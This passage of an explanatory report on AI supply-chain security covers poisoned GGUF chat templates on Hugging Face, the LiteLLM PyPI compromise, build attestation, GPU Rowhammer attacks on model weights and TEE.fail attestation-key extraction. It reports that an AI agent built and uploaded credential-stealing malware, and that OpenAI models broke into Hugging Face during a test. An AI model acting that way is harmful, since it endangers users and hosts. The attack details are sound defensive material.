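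Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on November 22 and 24 and replaced the templates on November 26, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the case. People who downloaded the models before the replacement have the hidden program on their computers, but not the instruction that would lead them to start it.

The number of victims is unknown. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Many people who downloaded a file may never have run the command.

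### Approving an exact version

Suppose the agency's security officer had read one of Mir2k's templates on November 24, found nothing wrong and put the model's name on a list of approved software. A colleague who installed the approved model by name on November 27 would have received the malicious template.

A more thorough check on November 24 could have caught the program, because nothing should follow the last tensor. But the officer would have had to know to look there, and Düzgün found no earlier public report of this combination of methods. A single check at download can cover only the version available that day and the tricks the checker knows about.

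A standard should therefore attach approval to an exact version. Cornelißen recommends recording the commit (the hub's identifier for one state of a repository) and the file's SHA-256 hash, distributing that file within the organization, and checking each new version again. The hash would also let the officer find every copy of a file that later turned out to be malicious. By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Cornelißen found that Ollama, another distributor of models, still offered a copy of one file with an identical hash. The copy's page showed 173 downloads.

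The hashes have to cover every file that affects the model's behavior. For a GGUF model, one hash covers the weights, the template and anything after the last tensor. For a safetensors model, the template is a separate file, so an agency that recorded only the hash of the weights would not notice if someone replaced the template.

This kind of approval takes work because publishers often have good reasons to change a template, such as fixing how a model calls tools, and each change would require a new check. ThreatRoundup suggests that organizations load their own reviewed template in place of the embedded one. This seems better for an agency, because it can then update the weights without also accepting the publisher's unreviewed template. A standard could also require GGUF loaders to reject files with unexplained data at the end, as safetensors loaders already do.

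### A malicious model without weights

In the same week, the security company JFrog found a repository that looked like a small version of Meta's Llama but contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys from the servers that run models. A new account had published it on November 24. The attack did not depend on the weights or the template. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's findings.

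JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had built, uploaded and tested the repository. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test set off the program, which collected the agent's API key and database password and posted them to Hugging Face.

The first version could run its code in several ways, including through pickle files. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most common software for loading such files, block this by default. The code could also run through the repository's configuration file, which directed the loader to Python files stored alongside the model. Loaders run such files only if the user gives permission, but some legitimate models need this permission too, and users can get into the habit of granting it.

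Five hours later, the account published a second model. It had no weights, so there was nothing for a pickle scanner to detect, and Hugging Face issued no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from a real victim.

A rule that allows only safetensors weights would not have stopped this second model. The rule has to cover the whole repository, for example by forbidding its code unless someone has reviewed that exact version. That would also cover cases like the one in HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). In May, the security company found a copy of an OpenAI release with a script that installed password-stealing software. According to Claw Times, the page showed more than 200,000 downloads, although HiddenLayer suspected that the attackers had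 inflated the number.

### How common malicious models are

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of repositories containing GGUF files at 226,310. The five malicious repositories were about one in 45,000 of these. The rate across all 3.27 million repositories was lower, about one in 650,000, because most of them do not contain GGUF files.

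Two other teams searched for malicious models in 2026 by running them and watching what they did to the computer. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, examined models uploaded between late March and early May. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) covers models in the PyTorch and Keras formats. Ali and Case also cite an earlier search with MalHug, a scanner that analyzed suspicious code without running it.

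| Search | Hugging Face models or repositories | Malicious | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, GGUF repositories | 226,310 | 5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| MalHug | 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |

The rates differ partly because the searches looked for different things. Düzgün's scan examined chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. Ali and Case's method would probably miss a poisoned template, because their tool detects harmful actions by the computer and a template only changes the text the model receives. Düzgün also counted only models that were still online on one day in November, which excluded any that Hugging Face had already removed. However, Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 models as real-world malware, and some of the rest may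 be demonstrations by security researchers.

All of these numbers depend on the quality of the detection tools, and the people who report the numbers generally built the tools. Düzgün published a free detection program, gguf-radar, together with the findings. Cornelißen independently confirmed parts of the case but had not tested the program. An attacker can disguise a template by encoding the trigger or spreading the condition over several parts. Fogel and colleagues expect this would defeat a scanner that searches for known patterns, so the count of five is a minimum. Malicious models are still probably rare, since even the highest rate in the table is below 0.04%.

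A buyer's risk depends on where it gets its models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the hub had more than 6,500 models with "uncensored" and similar labels in July. Five malicious ones would be about one in 1,300. A housing agency has no reason to download a model with such a label, and it can lower its risk further by starting from the developer's official page.

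Other reported numbers are much larger. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Many models in such counts could be dangerous even though nobody intended harm. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models listed in Protect AI's public database and found that public code on GitHub still referred to 22.1% of them. One, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and a warning about its pickle file. In the code patterns they extracted, the researchers found no sign that developers verified where a model came from. A warning on the hub evidently does not stop people from using a model, so a standard that relied on such warnings would need to require buyers to act on them.

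### What a hub can vouch for

Hugging Face states in its documentation page *Malware Scanning* that it scans every file of a repository at each commit. Changing a template, as in Mir2k's attack, therefore triggers a new scan, but this helps only if the scanner can recognize the change. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded models with poisoned templates, the hub's scanners flagged none of them. They informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, neither of which had committed to a fix when the paper came out. Cornelißen adds that, according to the documentation, the virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. A model with 9 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 4.5 GB, more than twice that limit.

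Scanners for pickle files also have gaps. Hugging Face's own tool, PickleScan, checks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, but ReversingLabs points out that attackers can use functions missing from the list. PickleScan detected 56% of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, and three other scanners detected 29%, 80% and 93%. This comparison favors the researchers' own tool, because the 41 are the models that it caught. Scanners can also give different results for the same model, and JFrog warns customers in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's scanner does not, or vice versa. A contract that requires a supplier to "scan all models" should therefore name the scanner, its version and the kinds of file it must cover.

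Templates may be easier to control than these results suggest. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in the GGUF files that were on Hugging Face in April. People could read that many, and the hub could then mark files that use a reviewed template and hold back files with a new one. A disguised malicious template would still be held back, because it would not match a reviewed one. The hub would have to take the template from the file itself, because Pillar Security found that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. Legitimate custom templates would also have to wait for review, which some publishers would resent.

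A hub can show that a file is the one a particular account uploaded at a particular time, and that certain scanners found nothing in it. Even with better scanning, it usually cannot show how a volunteer produced a quantized copy, whether the account's owner is honest, or whether the weights contain a backdoor. A signature from the original developer would show who approved the file, but most GGUF files come from volunteers.

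The hub's records can also be trusted only if the hub itself is secure. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI confirmed in a technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. The company also said that a review found no unauthorized code changes and that its software packages had the expected hashes, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that no outside investigator had confirmed these findings. The hash check covered Hugging Face's own software, not the millions of model files it hosts. An agency that had recorded its model's hash before July could download the file again and compare the hashes itself.

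## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

An agency that has recorded the exact version of its model still needs other software to use the model, and that software changes much more often. LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program call models from many companies through a single interface. The housing agency could use it to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a better one. LiteLLM needs access to the agency's API key for each company's service.

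Most Python programmers install packages like LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's installations at 15 to 20 million a week. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. They had stolen the project's publishing credential through a security tool, so they did not have to break into PyPI or change LiteLLM's source code.

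### From a security scanner to a publishing credential

The tool was Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran it in its automated process for building and releasing the package.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack back to March 19. The attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy and move 76 of the 77 tags on the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that a project can move from one state of its code to another. Anyone who requested the add-on by a moved tag got the attackers' code. A commit identifier is safer because it is a hash of the code.

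The malicious version of Trivy collected credentials from the machines it ran on. The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, used stolen credentials to compromise more than 40 JavaScript packages over the next three days, and then to compromise tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that let the attack reach LiteLLM, the company they run. Its build process installed Trivy without specifying a version. Every step of the process shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. And those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. (Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the theft on GitHub's build service, but LiteLLM's executives say everything ran on a competing one, CircleCI.)

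The scan would have helped LiteLLM meet a standard that required developers to scan their software. Scanners are attractive targets because they need to read so much of the system they inspect. A better standard would require developers to run the scanner in an environment without publishing credentials, and to install a version of it identified by its hash.

### Two malicious releases

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed LiteLLM's build process, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that no malicious code entered the project's main source code. The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

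Both versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and other secrets, encrypted what they found, and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to Snyk, they also tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster and installed a program that checked every five minutes for more software to run.

A bug in the malware exposed the attack. In version 1.82.8, the malicious code started a new copy of Python, which ran the malicious code again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, who was testing an add-on for the coding tool Cursor. The add-on depended on LiteLLM, so LiteLLM was installed without McMahon choosing it. McMahon used Claude to confirm that the copy on PyPI was malicious (Willison, 2026).

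McMahon posted a public warning on GitHub at 11:48. About an hour later, the attackers buried it under 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts, all within 102 seconds, and used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close it. They also used a compromised account to make 70 of the company's private repositories public, according to Proulx (2026).

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes, and Snyk says about three hours. PyPI is the most reliable source because it quarantined the package. It received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check whether they were affected.

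The download counts differ too. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000, and PyPI more than 119,000. PyPI's figure works out at about 780 downloads a minute, compared with a usual rate of around 1,700. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations took the latest version. The others had presumably specified an older one. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run bundle of software) also used fixed versions, and its users were unaffected.

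### Stolen credentials in August

PyPI removed the malicious versions the same day, but a stolen password works until its owner cancels it. In August, two security companies reported on files that the attackers appear to have collected. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* summarizes their findings. Hudson Rock examined an archive of 433,909 files, including 118,829 sets of data captured from build machines, and linked those sets to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK linked about 434,000 files to more than 2,500 organizations. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes the files as 434,000 "software pipelines", which seems to be a misreading.

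These numbers measure exposure and do not show that attackers broke into 2,500 organizations, since one company can account for many files and may have canceled its passwords in time. It is also unclear how much of the material came from LiteLLM. Datadog found that the malicious Trivy add-on copied the memory of build machines, so some of the material may date from that earlier stage.

### Build provenance

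Checking the downloaded files against the hashes on PyPI would not have revealed the malicious versions. Snyk explains that the hashes matched because the attackers had published the files with the project's real credential. But if the agency had locked its installation to version 1.82.6 and that version's hash, its installer would have rejected both malicious files.

Build provenance usually takes the form of a build attestation, a statement of how a file was made that the build system signs automatically. (This differs from the self-attestation in the withdrawn federal provisions.) A common format for build attestations is in-toto. A framework called SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines what they should contain and grades the build process:

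- At Level 1, a provenance record exists.
- At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

A build service that works this way fetches the source code, builds the package and computes its hash. It then signs a statement containing the hash, the source repository and the identity of the builder. Before installing a file f, the user's installer should accept it only if

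signature valid, and H(f) = h, and b = b\*, and r = r\*

H(f) is the hash that the installer computes from the file, and h, b and r are the hash, builder and repository in the signed statement. The installer must know the expected builder b\* and repository r\* from another source. Otherwise, attackers could build a malicious package from their own repository on an ordinary build service and get a valid statement about it.

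PyPI supports this through Trusted Publishers. The project registers its build system with PyPI, which gives that system a short-lived credential for each release instead of a permanent one. PyPI notes that the accompanying attestations let users detect a release that did not come through the project's usual process.

| Event | Would a provenance check have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Malicious Trivy release, March 19 | Probably not, because Trivy's own release system built it |
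| Theft of LiteLLM's credential | No, but a short-lived credential would have been much less useful to a thief |
| Malicious LiteLLM releases, March 24 | Yes, because the attackers uploaded them without using LiteLLM's build system |
| Malicious LiteLLM release, October 21 | Probably not, because LiteLLM's own release system built it |

The check would have worked on March 24 only if installers treated a missing attestation as a failure. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the attack, and an installer cannot require attestations from a project that never publishes them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, notes that for such projects, a mismatch between the source code and the published package can be a warning sign. After the attack, LiteLLM made this comparison for its previous 20 releases on PyPI and found no discrepancies.

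By October, LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, and had announced that it was adding SLSA provenance. Yet on October 21, as LiteLLM later acknowledged, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how this happened. In May, the master key to one of LiteLLM's internal tools ended up in a public repository. The company removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool, found a GitHub token with the organization owner's permissions, and through it obtained the tokens of two engineers. The attacker then overrode the restrictions on the release system, pointed it at a malicious repository, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

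Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week so it could publish releases more often, though Wang notes that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

A build attestation for version 1.107.0 would have correctly named LiteLLM's release system as the builder. The malicious repository might have revealed the attack, but only if the attestation included it and the installer compared it with the expected repository. Build provenance therefore protects against someone who steals a publishing password, but much less against someone who controls the release system. It is still worth having, because the October attacker had to get past several controls and switch some of them off, which left traces in the logs.

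PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes an installer ignore any version published within a recent period, such as the last three days. This would have protected users in both March and October, when PyPI froze the malicious release within two hours. However, urgent security fixes need an exception, and someone still has to find the malware during the wait. McMahon found it by installing it, so if everyone waited three days, discovery would depend more on the researchers who scan new packages.

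### What an SBOM would have told the agency

On the afternoon of March 24, the housing agency would have needed to know whether it had LiteLLM version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 installed anywhere. Checking only the packages it had chosen would not have been enough, because LiteLLM could have been installed with any package that depended on it. Snyk lists several widely used AI projects, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI, that acted that day to keep the two versions out of their own installations. With an SBOM that included indirect dependencies, the agency could have checked with one search.

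In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published the guidance *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. In July, CISA and 17 partner agencies updated the general list that any SBOM, including one for AI, should build on. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* separates metadata about the SBOM itself from data about each component. The table applies these general elements to the agency's model, with invented values.

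| Group | Element | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM metadata | Author and signature | Example Housing Agency, with its digital signature |
| SBOM metadata | Timestamp and SBOM version | December 1, 2026; version 3 |
| SBOM metadata | Data format and tool, with their versions | CycloneDX 1.6; ExampleScan 4.2 |
| SBOM metadata | Generation context | After the build, from the files on the server |
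| Component data | Name, version and producer | ExampleChat-8B, 4-bit; version 2.1; Example Labs |
| Component data | Identifier | The model's hub address and commit |
| Component data | Hash algorithm and value | SHA-256; the 64 characters computed from the file |
| Component data | License | Apache 2.0 |
| Component data | Dependency relationship | Included in the housing chatbot |

The component hash, new in 2026, matters for models because without it a quantized copy and its original could have the same entry. But the general elements only identify a model. A buyer would also want to know what data went into it, which model it was adapted from and how it performed in tests. CISA recognizes that AI systems may need additional elements, and leaves them out of the general list.

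An SBOM would not have stopped the attack. One generated from an infected machine could have listed LiteLLM 1.82.8 with the right name, version and hash, and nothing in the entry would have looked wrong until someone reported the malware. An SBOM could also miss affected systems. One made on March 23 would not have shown that an automated build installed the new version the next day. It would normally describe only the finished chatbot, but the malware could steal secrets from a programmer's laptop or a build machine. The agency would have needed the installation logs to identify those machines.

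An SBOM for LiteLLM also would not ordinarily have listed Trivy, because Trivy was a build tool, not a component of the product. A customer who read about the Trivy compromise on March 19 could not have used LiteLLM's SBOM to discover that LiteLLM was at risk. A standard could close this gap by requiring suppliers to keep a similar list of their build tools.

### AI assistants that install without checking

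Attestations and SBOMs can prevent an installation only if something checks them first. AI coding assistants now install many packages, and *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether they look at this evidence.

Shan asked assistants to install six research software projects in 1,920 trials. Each project came in nine versions. One was unmodified, and five added an SBOM, a signed release, a build attestation, a statement of the project's official channels, or all four. Two had a signature or an attestation from the wrong signer, and the last contained contradictory information about the project. The study used three models and two harnesses, the programs that give a model its task and run its commands. One harness asked for approval before each command.

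In 9 trials (0.5%), the assistants opened some of the added evidence before installing. They never ran a command to verify it, so they could not tell a valid signature from one by the wrong signer. All nine trials involved Claude Sonnet 5, which opened the evidence in 2.5% of its 360 trials. In a smaller test, three other models opened the evidence in one of 194 trials. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in the study at about a dollar per trial, opened none of the evidence in 50 trials.

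Asking for approval made no clear difference to the outcome, which occurred in 3 of 960 trials with the approval step and 6 of 960 without it. But a script granted every request, so the study does not show whether a careful person would have refused any.

Six projects are a small sample, and the assistants worked offline on local copies, whereas most people who installed LiteLLM got it from PyPI. Shan also used one fixed prompt per harness, and an assistant explicitly told to verify signatures might well do so, so the exact rate may not apply elsewhere. But people writing standards should not assume that assistants will check signatures without being told to.

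Shan concludes that the check belongs in the harness. An agency may do even better to put it in the package installer or in an internal copy of PyPI that all its machines must use, because people and automated builds also install packages without checking them. The rule could require the installer to refuse a package with a missing attestation, an invalid signature or an unexpected builder, and to log each decision. An assessor could test this by giving the installer a package with a valid attestation from the wrong builder, similar to those Shan prepared.

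Such a check is possible only if suppliers are required to publish attestations, but the requirement does little without the check. The requirement would also take time to introduce. In an earlier sample of 30 research projects, Shan found that two published signed releases, one had an attestation and none had an SBOM. If an agency applied the requirement to every package at once, it could probably install very little. It could start with packages that handle credentials, such as LiteLLM, and use a cooldown and locked versions for the rest.

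## Hardware attacks that flip memory bits or forge attestations

An agency that has checked its model and its software still depends on the machine that runs them. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto changed a model's weights in a graphics card's memory, and a hash check of the stored file cannot detect such a change. The same year, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted keys that servers use to prove what software they are running.

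### How repeated reading flips a bit

A GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) usually has its own memory, and a program copies the model's weights there before using them. Each memory cell holds one bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the card refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows nearby. If a program opens one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip. This attack, called Rowhammer, has worked on the main memory of ordinary computers for more than a decade.

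*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The card refreshes its memory about every 23 milliseconds, and a program had to open a row at least 12,300 times within that period to flip a bit nearby. The memory's defense tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbors early. But it could track only 16 rows in each bank (a block of memory), so the researchers overwhelmed it with decoy rows.

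They searched each of four memory banks for 30 hours and found eight bits in total that they could flip. The same search found none on an A100, a data center card with a different type of memory (HBM2e), or on a laptop's RTX 3080. These cards may still be vulnerable. The A100's memory corrects single-bit errors by itself, which could have hidden some flips.

The attack does not require physical access. The attacker rents time on the same card as the victim, finds weak bits in the attacker's own share of the memory, and releases that memory so the victim's program receives it. This works only if the operator lets strangers share a card.

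### Why one exponent bit can ruin a model

Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction M. Leaving aside a few special cases, the value is

±2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has E = 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, or 30, and changes the weight to 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005. Most weights in a trained model are smaller than 1, so their first exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies them by 65,536. The enormous weight then dominates the others in the model's calculations.

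Lin and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers that choose among 1,000 categories. The table gives each classifier's accuracy before and after one such flip.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each of which stored a different weight over the weak bit. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. The damage depended heavily on the bit's position within the weight. Of the four flips the team tested, two hit the first exponent bit. The other two hit the fraction and never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

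An agency would quickly notice if its chatbot collapsed like this. A hidden change would be worse, and the paper cites earlier research that used bit flips to insert backdoors. To do that, an attacker would need to flip particular bits, and would have few options with eight weak bits in arbitrary places.

In either case, the file on disk would still have the right hash. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes narrowing the gap by computing hashes on the GPU. Hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, which discourages operators from repeating the check. A faster method would let them recheck the weights while the model is in use. However, it would catch a flipped weight only at the next check, and protecting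 the check itself from tampering depends on Intel features that were not yet available.

### Error correction and the 2026 attacks

The A6000 has an optional defense called ECC (error-correcting code), which stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This lets the card repair one flipped bit, or detect but not repair two. If three or more bits flip, it may "correct" the data to another wrong value and continue running. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. They considered this overhead reasonable because ECC would have stopped their attack. AMD's security notice *GPUHammer* also cites ECC as protection for AMD cards with GDDR6, the type of memory the A6000 uses.

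In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on three new attacks, called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. They flip bits in a graphics card's page tables, which record where each program's memory is. A program that corrupts its own entry can read and change other programs' memory. GPUBreach then used bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the whole computer. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers tested 25 cards with GDDR6 and found most of them vulnerable, but could not compromise newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

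ECC stopped all of these attacks, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defense. Then, in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to open the rows that cause the bit flips much more often than the decoys. The table uses their comparison of the five attacks on the A6000.

| Attack | Flipped bits per GB, ECC off | Most serious result | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined models | Yes |
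| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the computer | Yes |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the computer | Yes |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Control of the computer | Yes |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the computer | No |

With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC. Across four card models, the team found 387 places where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes and two places where three did. The A6000 was the only card on which they could test the attack with ECC switched on, because the cloud company that rented them the other three did not offer the option. Double errors crashed the A6000 about once an hour.

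They also took over the computer from an ordinary user's program. In one version, a triple error got past ECC unnoticed. In another, the program used the roughly 10 milliseconds between the detection of a double error and the shutdown. The second version worked only when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a card can reach, was switched off. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

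In August, NVIDIA published new guidance that warns against treating ECC as a complete defense, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research. The guidance also advises operators to switch on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card. A driver update alone does not solve the problem.

A 2025 contract that required "ECC enabled" would have followed the manufacturer's advice and been out of date about a year later. A rule against sharing a card with strangers is likely to last longer because it removes the attacker's easiest way in, whatever weaknesses the memory turns out to have. It costs more because the agency has to pay for a whole card. It also doesn't help if malicious software is already running on the agency's own machine, so ECC and the IOMMU are still worth requiring.

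### Trusted execution environments and hardware attestation

An agency that rents a whole server still has to trust the cloud company's administrators, who could ordinarily read applicants' questions or replace the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to prevent this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which protects an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer that can share a server with others). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the administrators' software never receives, and detects if that software tries to alter the memory.

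The agency cannot see any of this from its own office. It relies on hardware attestation, a statement signed by a chip about what software is running on it:

1. As the virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the chip computes a hash of its initial software, called the measurement.
2. The chip puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a private key. That key derives from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
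3. The agency uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
4. The agency compares the measurement, m, with the value m\* that it expects for the software it approved.
5. If everything matches, the agency sends the virtual machine its confidential data, or the key to an encrypted model.

In short, the agency accepts the report only if

signature valid, and m = m\*

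As with a signed model file, a match does not show that the software is safe, a limit that Asad and colleagues stress. The procedure also assumes that the private key never leaves the chip.

### How TEE.fail extracted the keys

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack made public in October 2025. The team built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the data passing through. The data is encrypted, but deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker can therefore recognize a value without decrypting it.

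This is enough to reveal a signing key. To sign a report, a program chooses a secret number that it uses only once. It fills a small table with precomputed values, then uses successive bits of the secret to choose which entries to look up. Suppose the table has four entries, whose encrypted forms are K7, P2, R9 and W4. The attacker records these as the program fills the table. If the program later reads R9, it must have looked up the third entry, so the next two bits of the secret are 10.

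Once the attacker knows the one-time secret k, ordinary algebra gives the private key d:

d = (s × k − z) / r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two parts of the signature, z is the hash of the signed message, n is a public constant, and the division is modular. The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side, so they need to observe only one signature.

The team extracted a key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. That key certifies the keys used to sign reports, so the team could sign a report about any software on any computer. The owner of a rented server could use such a key to convince the housing agency that its approved chatbot was running in a TEE, while reading every question or running a different model.

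An earlier estimate put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly on secondhand equipment. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which the server's owner can do. For a related attack called Battering RAM, researchers used a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where most of them work. That attack affected servers with an older type of memory.

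| Maker | Affected products | What the TEE.fail team did | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | SGX and TDX on 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors | Extracted attestation keys and signed false reports | Physical attacks of this kind are out of scope |
| AMD | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 EPYC processors | Extracted a program's signing key from a protected virtual machine | Out of scope, and no fix planned |
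| NVIDIA | Confidential Computing on H100, H200, B100 and B200 GPUs | Presented another GPU's valid report as their own | Physical controls reduce the risk |

NVIDIA's attestation reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the team could borrow a report from a GPU elsewhere instead of breaking into one. They then ran an unprotected chatbot interface that still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

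### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat model

Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), responded that TEEs were never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Both companies had indeed published this exclusion years earlier. But Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, found that the chipmakers did not state it prominently, and counted more than a dozen organizations that made misleading or false claims about the protection. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that users cannot know whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

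The exclusion is awkward for cloud customers because, as Asad and colleagues point out, the company that owns the building usually also runs the software. The customer uses a TEE because it does not trust the company's administrators, yet it has to trust the same company not to open the server. Using a TEE can still be sensible because it protects against a hacker who takes over the administrators' software remotely, and far more people can attempt that than can enter a guarded data center with a circuit board.

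*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for confirming who controls a server, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update. Its early TEEs used a stronger method that gave a different result each time they encrypted the same data, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory, and servers now need to protect a terabyte or more.

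Restricting physical access does not prevent every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

### Counterfeit and altered parts

Someone could also tamper with a server before the data center receives it. Counterfeiting is well documented. In 2012, the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeiting in the defense supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Many were old chips that sellers had salvaged from scrap and relabeled as new. Consumers are commonly sold fake graphics cards, often old models with firmware altered to report a newer name. The sellers want money, and the usual danger is that the part works badly or fails early.

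There is less public evidence of parts altered for spying. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the National Security Agency intercepting shipments of network equipment to install surveillance devices. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

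Inspectors compare a suspect part with a genuine one under a microscope, X-ray it and test its electrical behavior. They may also destroy a few parts from each batch by opening them. These methods are good at finding relabeled chips, but they could easily miss a small malicious change inside a chip with billions of transistors.

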